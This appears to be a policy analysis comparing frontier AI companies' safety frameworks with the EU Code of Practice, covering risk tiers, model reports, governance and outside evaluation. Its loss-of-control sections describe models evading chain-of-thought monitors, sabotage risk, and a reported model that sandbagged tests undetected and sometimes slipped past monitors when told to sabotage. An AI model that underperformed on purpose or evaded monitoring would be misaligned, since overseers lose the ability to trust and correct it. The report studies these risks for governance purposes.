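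But monitoring starts only after release, when an operation may already be under way, and closing accounts later cannot reverse an election result. It also works only on services the developer controls. Google notes that anyone who obtains a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards. That person would also escape the developer's monitoring.

Tests before release can also be informative, even with simulated targets. In the voter suppression scenario, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.6 differed by almost 18 percentage points. The gap between a helpful-only model and the finished version, which refused outright, shows how much the results depend on safety training.

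On balance, OpenAI has a good case for using monitoring as well as testing, and the Code already requires both. Its case for leaving the tier undefined is much weaker. It could, for example, define the tier by how much human labour a detected operation still needed, and use monitoring evidence to decide whether a model had reached it.

### Loss of control

OpenAI defines loss of control as "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which is very close to the Code's definition. OpenAI also includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, a list that comes from SB 53.

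Its three tiers combine general ability with the ability to deceive. A model at the lowest tier completes complex tasks but doesn't match human experts, and it deceives only in narrow situations set up to provoke it. A model at the middle tier works at about the level of an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that monitor its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). A model at the highest tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control.

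OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement, which the Preparedness Framework already tracked. In CBRN, the upper two tiers mention only biological and chemical threats, which OpenAI also tracked already. For nuclear and radiological risks, OpenAI promises further research, as it did before, and argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. In both categories, the compliance document is firm only on risks that the voluntary policy covered in 2025, and its coverage of the risks the Code added is still provisional.

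Google writes about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and does not use "loss of control" as a heading. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 of Google's framework treated this risk in an exploratory way. Version 3.1 defines a level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it understands its circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that, in Google's words, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

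Google then has to assess the risk periodically, including from high-risk uses inside the company. If it finds the internal risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. The process is lighter than for the levels Google considers critical. It requires no safety case, and Google can accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies.

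Two critical levels cover models that speed up or fully automate AI research, and Google describes the safeguards for this whole group of risks as provisional. Version 3.1 still tightens the framework by attaching specific duties to a capability level well short of full automation.

Anthropic covers the subject in both of its documents. Version 3.0 of its voluntary policy added a category for sabotage by AI systems that a company relies on heavily. The current version, 3.4, applies the category to systems that could plausibly cause "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, a model used inside an AI company could manipulate how its successors are trained. Anthropic's own plan for this category is mainly to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk.

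In the September card, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also rated Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert tasks without detection, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic added sabotage to its voluntary policy as well, so the Code is less likely to be the reason it covers sabotage than the reason it covers manipulation.

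xAI moved in the opposite direction. The limit on dishonesty that it removed in June 2026 had been its measurable criterion for loss of control.

The frameworks remain weak on safeguards. The December 2025 scoring found that companies' measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and typically amounted to open research directions. Google's new level partly addresses that criticism. OpenAI's tiers describe increasingly dangerous models but don't specify which safeguards each would require.

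### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but its voluntary policy covers fewer risks than it used to. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that the February 2026 rewrite of the policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations. Cyber operations had never been a formal category with a threshold, but Anthropic had listed them as a capability under "active assessment". Anthropic did not explain the removals in the new text. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

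The gap remained in July 2026. Version 3.4 has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyber, nuclear or radiological risks. The closest it comes to covering these is listing weapons development among the fields in which automated research could threaten international security, but Anthropic says it will evaluate only AI research for now.

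Anthropic's general reason for keeping the policy narrow is that it wants to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It handles broader legal requirements in separate documents. It uses "catastrophic" to mean harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. This threshold is much higher than SB 53's, and a radiological attack could kill many people without meeting it.

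Williams and Freund's suggestion probably does not explain the removal of cyber, because Anthropic evidently regards cyberattacks as a potential catastrophe. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require frontier developers to test for four catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists these as offensive cyber operations, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates its own research and development.

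Anthropic assesses manipulation under a framework written to meet legal duties, but left it out of both its voluntary policy and its proposal for a law. Of the Code's four risk categories, Anthropic would be least likely to have included manipulation on its own.

Anthropic removed cyber risks from its voluntary policy but continued to work on them. The September card has a full chapter on cyber capabilities and safeguards, and Anthropic restricts what the generally available version of the model will do in this field. The card also has a long section on chemical and biological tests, but no corresponding section on nuclear and radiological risks. The compliance framework covers these two risks more broadly than the voluntary policy does, but the public record does not show what testing this has led to.

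According to the card, the compliance framework also serves the EU's Code as well as California's law, a point Anthropic's announcement had left vague. The framework has tiers for all four of the Code's categories, while Anthropic's better-known voluntary policy has tiers for only two.

The table compares risk coverage just before the Code with coverage in the latest versions discussed here. For xAI, it includes only manipulation and loss of control, and starts from its August 2025 framework.

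| Category | Company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Anthropic | Thresholds in the voluntary policy | All four kinds in the compliance framework; only chemical and biological in the voluntary policy |
| CBRN | OpenAI | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Three tiers, the upper two for biological and chemical only; nuclear and radiological still under research |
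| CBRN | Google | Threshold | Threshold, plus a lower tracked level |
| Cyber offence | Anthropic | Under assessment, no threshold | Tiers in the compliance framework; no threshold in the voluntary policy |
| Cyber offence | OpenAI | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Cyber offence | Google | Threshold | Threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | Anthropic | No threshold | Provisional tiers in the compliance framework; none in the voluntary policy |
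| Harmful manipulation | OpenAI | Removed in April 2025 | Named, "exploratory", no tiers |
| Harmful manipulation | Google | No threshold | "Exploratory" threshold with a recommended security level |
| Harmful manipulation | xAI | No threshold | General promise of criteria for each identified risk |
| Loss of control | Anthropic | Covered through thresholds for automated AI research | Tiers in the compliance framework; sabotage and automated research in the voluntary policy |
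| Loss of control | OpenAI | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy under research | Three tiers, exploratory except for self-improvement |
| Loss of control | Google | Early approach to deceptive models; thresholds for AI research | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness; two critical levels for AI research |
| Loss of control | xAI | Numerical limit on dishonesty in one test | General promise of criteria for each identified risk |

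## Risk tiers, model reports and responsibility for decisions

After identifying a risk, a signatory must decide how much of it to accept. The Code prescribes the steps for making this decision but lets the company choose the standard, which it must justify to the AI Office. The Code sets no limit such as a maximum probability that a model helps to cause a mass-casualty attack.

### The steps in the Code

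The steps come from Commitments 3, 4 and 7 in Zacherl's copy of the text. A signatory must:

1. define measurable risk tiers, based on what a model is capable of;
2. estimate the probability and severity of the harm;
3. add a safety margin;
4. decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable;
5. go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it is;
6. explain the decision to the AI Office in a Model Report.

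The tiers can also take account of what a model tends to do (its propensities), as well as what it can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The Code requires tiers for the four risks it names, but a company may use different criteria for any other risk if tiers are unsuitable. OpenAI's lack of a tier for manipulation, one of the four, is therefore harder to defend. xAI has the same problem with loss of control, unless its confidential Framework contains proper tiers.

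The Code requires measurable risk tiers, but these mainly describe a model's abilities. The company explains separately how it will use the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and that judgment need not be measurable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) therefore overstates the requirement when it paraphrases the measure as a duty to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk".

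CSET explains that the company compares its risk estimates with criteria it has set in advance. Under the Code, it can give these estimates as numbers, such as a percentage range and a range of damage in euros, or in words, such as "moderate" or a statement that a harm is unlikely but would have a high impact.

The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its capabilities, or that users or the model itself get around the safeguards. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size.

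If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must act before proceeding. It can withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw a version already on sale. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) calls this a "go/no-go" decision. Because the rule covers development and use as well as release, a company might have to stop training a model or stop its own staff from using one.

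The Model Report must give a detailed justification for the company's decision to go ahead, including the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must describe how the company made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The company also supplies all relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards.

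The model report must also specify how the company intends the model to behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* says the Code formalised an existing practice here, since OpenAI already had its Model Spec and Anthropic had its constitution for Claude.

The model report is due by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it immediately submits an interim version with its justification for releasing the model. The AI Office therefore learns the company's reasons when the model is on the market or about to be, and does not approve releases in advance.

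### How OpenAI and Google apply them

In OpenAI's tiers for cyber offence, a Tier 1 model offers about as much help as public resources do, or materially helps with known attack methods. A Tier 2 model gives small organisations a substantial advantage, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

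The CBRN tiers follow the same pattern. At Tier 2, a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. At Tier 3, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

To place a model in a tier, OpenAI first runs tests with pass marks it set in advance. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so OpenAI also consults experts and has them attack the model. It treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools and prompting may bring out more. OpenAI's safety margin consists of this treatment and its practice of assuming that a model has crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

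OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but its public text does not define those levels. Its unpublished Framework may define them, and may also link each tier to safeguards, as the Code requires.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework presents the decision as a five-step process. Google identifies the risks, assesses how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, applies safeguards, assesses the risk that remains, and decides whether to accept it. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the GovAI team, many of these elements existed before, but the new version arranges them more clearly.

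Google's rules for the last step are more explicit than OpenAI's. If a model has reached none of Google's capability levels, Google deems the risk acceptable. If it has reached one for misuse, Google may release it externally only after judging that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how often people have caused similar harm.

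Google also considers what other companies' models can do. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a rival has already released a similar model with few safeguards. This is partly reasonable, since holding back a model achieves little if attackers can already use an equivalent one. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the standard for all of them. The basic test under the Code is whether the risks from the company's own model are acceptable.

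Google's rules for unreleased models are also narrower than the Code's. For misuse, Google requires these safeguards only for external release, because it believes background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its own staff. For AI research and misalignment, it also requires them for high-risk internal uses. Google's only condition for developing such models further is adequate security.

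Google's safety margin is mainly a set of "alert thresholds", which it sets slightly below its critical levels so that no model crosses a critical level unnoticed between assessments. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates and draws up a response plan. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may be to raise the threshold. This is reasonable if the original threshold was too cautious, but Google does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell when or how often it moves them.

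### Tracked Capability Levels

The biggest change in version 3.1 of Google's framework is a second, lower set of levels, called Tracked Capability Levels. The existing Critical Capability Levels mark the point at which a model without safeguards could cause "severe" harm, while the new ones cover harm that is "significant but not severe". Google has defined Tracked Capability Levels for CBRN and for stealth and situational awareness, but not for cyberattacks or manipulation.

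A tracked level triggers a lighter form of the same process, without a safety case. The GovAI reviewer welcomed the new levels because earlier versions had tied safeguards mainly to the levels for severe harm. The reviewer also recommended that other companies consider something similar.

The weakness of Google's tiers is in their definitions. For CBRN risks, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the two levels differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and that Google does not explain what this difference means in practice. Two careful assessors could easily assign the same model to different levels. OpenAI at least illustrates severe harm with a number of deaths and a sum of money. The reviewer also considered the stealth level too vague, because Google does not specify which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

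How much the new levels tighten Google's framework depends on where Google draws a line that it has not published.

### Keeping Model Reports up to date

Under the Code, a company must update a Model Report whenever it has reason to think its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this six-month update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

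OpenAI adopts this schedule with small differences that all favour OpenAI. It promises to "determine whether to update" the report every six months, whereas the Code requires an update by default. The Code's first exception applies only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has) are unchanged. OpenAI applies it if the capabilities alone have not "materially" changed. A model that gained access to new tools could therefore be exempt under OpenAI's wording but not under the Code's. However, OpenAI says elsewhere that it will update a report if new uses of a model materially increase the risk, which covers the most worrying cases.

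Google's framework has no section on Model Reports. It says that Google aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The framework doesn't mention Google's much broader commitment as a signatory of the Code, which is to provide a report on every covered model by the time of release.

Some of Google's wording nonetheless seems to come from the Code's rule on updates. Google will reassess a new version of a model if it has gained meaningful capabilities and this could "materially undermine the justification for why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable". The Code's test for updating a Model Report is worded almost identically.

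### GPT-6 Astra under two frameworks

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good test of whether a compliance document adds anything to a voluntary policy, because OpenAI's two documents describe the same danger in nearly the same words. The Preparedness Framework places a model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, and Tier 3 of the Frontier Governance Framework repeats both. The main difference is that Tier 3's first condition refers to a "tool-augmented" model, but OpenAI also reads the Critical level as describing what Astra can do "with the right tools and access".

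On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had rated previous models no higher than "High". OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, isolated the environments in which it tested the model, and began to monitor all of Astra's agentic work for risky actions. In practice, this was a safety margin, since OpenAI acted before it had established that Astra had reached the Critical level.

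By 1 September OpenAI had established this. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and while doing so found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

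OpenAI released Astra two days later, on 3 September, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. The table compares what the two frameworks contributed.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Level reached | Critical | Tier 3, judging by its wording |
| Before release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | No release if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
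| Development and internal use | Safeguards required at this level | Covers some internal use, where a model might get around oversight; no safeguards specific to Tier 3 |
| Written reasons | None that OpenAI mentions in its announcements | A justification, with the conditions under which it may fail |
| Later review | None that OpenAI mentions in its announcements | A decision every six months on whether to update the Model Report |

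OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, required Astra's safeguards even for internal use, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI refers to that framework in both announcements but doesn't mention the Frontier Governance Framework, which had then been public for more than two months.

OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. A delay caused by a failed risk criterion is one of the better signs that a framework affects what a company does. But OpenAI attributes this delay to its voluntary policy and to an earlier incident, in which agents based on other models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test. The Code may also have influenced the decision, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests it did.

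The compliance document adds an obligation to explain the decision to a regulator, which has some value. For instance, if OpenAI told the AI Office that its justification depended on users being unable to get around Astra's refusals, it would have to reopen the assessment if someone found a reliable way to do so. The Preparedness Framework may lead to the same result, but under that framework OpenAI answers mainly to itself.

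Astra also exposed a gap in the tiers. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, but Tier 3 is the highest in the May 2026 version of OpenAI's framework. Once Astra met the description of Tier 3, OpenAI needed a higher tier for cyber offence, at least in its confidential Framework. The Code also calls for an estimate of when a developer's models will pass the highest tier reached so far, which OpenAI can't give without a higher tier. Google has only one critical level for cyberattacks and would face the same problem once a model reached it.

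Astra's tier for loss of control is less clear. A Tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and could sometimes get past internal monitors when told to sabotage a task. OpenAI had instructed the model to evade its monitors in these tests. In other tests, Astra respected restrictions more consistently than its predecessor.

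Whether "sometimes" under instruction counts as "reliably" is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI does not name a tier in the card's safety overview. The answer matters because one of OpenAI's safeguards for Astra is the same kind of monitoring, and the Code requires the safety margin to allow for a model that can subvert that monitoring.

### Who decides and who checks

Commitment 8 of the Code concerns the people behind these decisions. It distinguishes four responsibilities:

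- oversight, where a board committee or another independent body supervises how the company manages systemic risk;
- ownership, where the executives in charge of research and products manage the risks that their own work creates;
- support and monitoring, where an executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer, helps to assess the risks and checks how others manage them;
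- assurance, where internal auditors or their equivalent tell the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

A company that divides the work in this way is presumed to satisfy Measure 8.1, though it may choose another structure. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar structure with "three lines of defense". The research team is the first line and reports to the chief executive, while risk managers and internal auditors form the other two and report to the board. The separation is meant to ensure that a head of research who wants to release a model is not the only person judging whether it is safe.

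The company's management bodies must also check whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a healthy "risk culture". Signs of this include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities.

On 28 October 2026, the EU's Publications Office issued the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". The report analyses the legal text, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations on what to do first and a detailed checklist. It appeared more than fifteen months after the Code, when OpenAI and Google had already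 written their governance sections.

European Commission guidance in the same report confirms that a company must describe in its Framework how it allocates responsibilities. In public, OpenAI does this only in part. It names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider of its models in the EU and the company responsible for complying with the Code. OpenAI Ireland's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". A separate American company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for compliance in California.

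This satisfies the need for a named overseer, but it is unclear how much the Irish board can do. OpenAI does not say whether the board can block a release, or whether it sees a Model Report before the AI Office does. The framework mentions the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on whether a model is safe to deploy, but states no link between it and the Irish board. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it decides to deploy a model. Neither announcement about Astra mentions the Irish board.

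OpenAI is less clear about the other three responsibilities. It does not say which executive owns the risks, which one monitors them independently, or who provides assurance. It does mention legal and compliance reviews that check whether staff follow its framework, and it lists several executives who can propose changes to the framework, including the heads of preparedness and safety systems.

Google says even less, in a governance section of three sentences. It says it has clearly defined responsibilities and allocated them "across all levels of the organization", which is the Code's phrase apart from the spelling, and that legal, compliance and safety reviews have escalation procedures. Elsewhere, an unnamed "appropriate governance function" decides whether to accept a risk. The GovAI reviewer objected that the section does not identify who makes which decisions, who can block a release,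 or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Even so, version 3.1 was Google's first with a governance section, so the Code may have prompted it to address the subject. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* had looked for more specific arrangements in its December 2025 scoring, such as an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees all decisions involving risk. Google's three sentences mention none of them.

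### Checking the framework itself

In the Code's yearly framework assessment, a company checks whether its rules are still adequate for its current models and those it expects to have over the next twelve months. It then checks whether it has followed those rules, records any failures and the reasons for them, and plans how to correct them.

Each year, Google will assess its framework and whether it has followed it, and the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review the result. OpenAI will assess whether its framework is adequate under both California's SB 53 and the Code, but it promises to look for failures to follow the framework and draw up a remediation plan only "for the EU Code of Practice". This is one of the few places where a company's text shows a specific duty that the Code added and SB 53 apparently did not.

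OpenAI will present important changes to the Irish board and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will publish a changelog with its reasons within 30 days. The public should therefore learn why OpenAI changed a tier, but may never learn if it failed to follow its own rules, because neither company promises to publish its assessments. The Code's provision on notifying the AI Office covers the Framework and its updates but does not mention the assessments, although the Office can ask for evidence that a company has followed the Code.

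### How much depends on internal judgment

Critics accept that companies now describe their decisions in more detail, but doubt that these descriptions constrain the companies much. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that the current requirements leave providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Because companies use different methods, baselines and formats, the results are hard to compare.

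OpenAI and Google define their risk tiers differently. OpenAI's Tier 2 for CBRN covers help for "novice actors" compared with the tools available in 2021. Google's critical level covers help for "low to medium resourced actors" compared with a world without generative AI. The baselines are similar, but Google's level would cover an expert with little money and OpenAI's would not. The two companies could therefore honestly report different conclusions to the AI Office about equally dangerous models.

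Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers decide what "safe" means, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing, but that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

She somewhat overstates the gap, at least for signatories. A Model Report must describe how the company decided to proceed, and the company must track "key decisions" in its risk assessment so it can show them to the AI Office on request. But the Office has to know what to ask for, and the public sees none of it. A choice to stop testing a week early could easily go unrecorded if the company did not consider it a key decision.

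The companies give reasons for relying on judgment. Google says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. It also says it wants safeguards to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", and cannot always predict which ones future models will need. OpenAI says its tests are only proxies for real danger, so it has to weigh how robust each result is.

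Astra supports them on this point. If OpenAI had defined a tier in May by a score on ExploitBench, that tier would have been of little use by August, when the model got everything right and may have seen some of the answers. The attack on a real browser was better evidence, and experts had to set it up and interpret it.

That is a good argument for using judgment to decide which tier a model has reached, but a weaker one for leaving the acceptable level of risk undefined after that decision. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where attackers tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that further safeguards were in place in case the model failed to refuse. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, but nothing it has published indicates whether an 80% refusal rate would also have been enough.

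## External evaluation

A company that tests its own models has an interest in the results, so the Code requires signatories to have independent outsiders test them as well. In their public frameworks, OpenAI and Google treat outside testing as optional.

### The duty and its exceptions

Under Appendix 3.5 of Zacherl's copy of the Code, a signatory "will ensure" that qualified independent evaluators assess the model "with regards to the systemic risk", in addition to running its own tests. Read with the rest of the chapter, this applies to every risk the signatory has identified, including at least the four compulsory ones. A signatory that commissions an outside test for biological weapons would therefore still need one for manipulation.

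External tests are part of the full risk assessment that a company must complete before it puts a model on the market. The company repeats the assessment when it updates its Model Report, but it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. It does not need outside evaluators for the quick automated checks it runs during development.

To count as independent, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. The Code does not specify whether a fee creates financial dependence. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would presumably fail the test, but the status of one with many paying clients is less clear. An evaluator must also have:

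- significant expertise in the risk, along with skill and experience in evaluating models;
- appropriate protocols for keeping information secure;
- an agreement to protect commercial secrets, if it needs access to them.

The company must give outside evaluators the same kinds of resources it gives its own teams. Where appropriate, these include the model's chain of thought, its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Evaluators also need information about training data and earlier test results, enough computing power, and engineers who can fix bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is. Under the Code, an evaluation period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their express permission.

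A company can do without outside evaluators in two cases, one of which is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The same test can exempt a company from publishing summaries. A flagship release is usually too capable to pass this test. The reference model may predate the Code and so may never have had an outside evaluation. If it later loses its status as a reference model, the company has six months to find another or carry out the work it skipped.

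In the other case, the company cannot appoint a qualified external evaluator. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It may then proceed without the evaluation, but must count its absence as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, Measure 3.5 also requires a company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The company must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators. It may not retaliate against those who follow certain rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Similarly safe models are exempt from this duty too, but a company is not exempt because it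 failed to find evaluators.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI devotes one paragraph of its Frontier Governance Framework to outside experts. It "may solicit and obtain" their input to help assess systemic risk or judge whether safeguards are sufficient. The process "may include" independent evaluators, stress tests of safeguards when a model approaches a new risk tier, and opinions for the Safety Advisory Group. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists "resource-intensive third party evaluations" among the evidence it considers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. It does not promise to commission a third-party evaluation for any particular model or risk, and it sets no minimum for evaluators' time or access.

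Google's framework provides for involving external parties "as needed", which leaves the decision to Google. Under the Code, outside evaluation is the default, and a company has to justify leaving it out.

Similarly, Anthropic's December 2025 announcement about its compliance framework describes risk tiers, mitigations, protection of model weights and incident response, but not the use of outside evaluators. The framework does mention an independent review of security controls, but that review checks whether someone could steal the model, not what the model can do.

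The outside help recorded in xAI's August 2025 framework was advice on its biological-weapons filter, which is much less than an evaluation of the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI "sometimes lack" several things, including "genuinely independent audits". This criticism covers the five companies as a group, so it doesn't establish how xAI compares with the others.

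The permissive wording matches the industry's own position. In August 2025, a month after the Code made outside assessments a duty for signatories, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that developers "may engage" outside assessors at the times and depth most likely to produce useful results. Because the Code's standards partly follow industry practice, this view could influence what counts as "adequate" access, but it cannot make the assessments optional, since the Code says signatories "will ensure" them.

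The Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, in which outsiders check how a developer ran its own tests and whether the conclusions follow, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders apply independent methods. The Code requires outsiders to "conduct model evaluations", which is closer to a robustness assessment.

### Anthropic's review of its Risk Reports

Anthropic's most detailed commitment to outside scrutiny is in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and it mainly involves outsiders checking the company's own findings. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, separate from the Model Reports that the AI Office receives. The company says it will "work toward" having outsiders read the Risk Reports with few or no redactions and comment on them publicly.

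In a full review, the reviewer receives the report within a week after Anthropic's board does and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic may remove material only if the law requires it or if withholding the material is necessary to protect its legal rights. The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, how the company could reduce the risks further and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Reviewing organisations may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work may have no close personal ties to its staff.

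Anthropic must arrange such a review only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits information that an outsider would need to judge the risk. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because of automated research.

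Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, to request an external review of any Risk Report, or part of one, even when these conditions are not met. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewers. This tightened the policy, since management no longer decides alone whether outsiders review a report or who they are. However, a review that the Trust requests may be private, so the public might never learn its findings.

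Very little connects this arrangement to the Code. Anthropic refers to SB 53 in the policy but cites no European rule as a reason for the reviews, and it explains their origin differently in its notes on the policy's versions. By the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that its models had reached an earlier threshold for automated research, so it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. METR had already reviewed a pilot report of this kind.

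Some of Anthropic's commitments to outside scrutiny also predate the Code. Its October 2024 policy added input from outside experts on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. The paper *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (May 2025) noted that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to having a third party check whether they followed their own frameworks. Anthropic still plans such a check about once a year.

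The design of the reviews also suggests that they were not created to satisfy Appendix 3.5. They take place on a set schedule rather than with each model release, and the reviewer assesses a document after the models it covers are in use. The material they produce could still be useful in a Model Report.

### Outside tests in practice

AI developers let outside organizations test unreleased models before the Code existed. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against releasing that version. The mention of an outside evaluator in a later system card is therefore not, by itself, evidence of the Code's influence.

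The evaluator METR listed ten pieces of work with Anthropic or OpenAI in its *Updates* between October 2025 and early November 2026, after the Code's duties took effect.

| Published | Company | What METR did | Evaluation of a model before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | OpenAI | Reviewed the methods of OpenAI's risk experiments on gpt-oss | No, a review of methods |
| 28 October 2025 | Anthropic | Reviewed the pilot report on sabotage risk | No |
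| 12 March 2026 | Anthropic | Reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 | No |
| 26 March 2026 | Anthropic | Attacked part of the internal system for monitoring AI agents | No |
| 8 May 2026 | Anthropic | Reviewed the February Risk Report on automated research | No |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI | Evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic | Evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes |
| 20 October 2026 | Anthropic | Reviewed the August Risk Report on misalignment | No |
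| 22 October 2026 | OpenAI | Attacked the internal system for monitoring AI agents, with a Redwood Research employee | No |
| 5 November 2026 | Anthropic | Reviewed the August Risk Report on automated research | No |

Only the evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 clearly match what Appendix 3.5 describes. METR's list has no pre-release evaluation of a Google or xAI model, or of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Other evaluators may have tested those models, and the lack of a METR evaluation is not a breach. But METR, the best-known evaluator, does not routinely publish a result for each flagship release.

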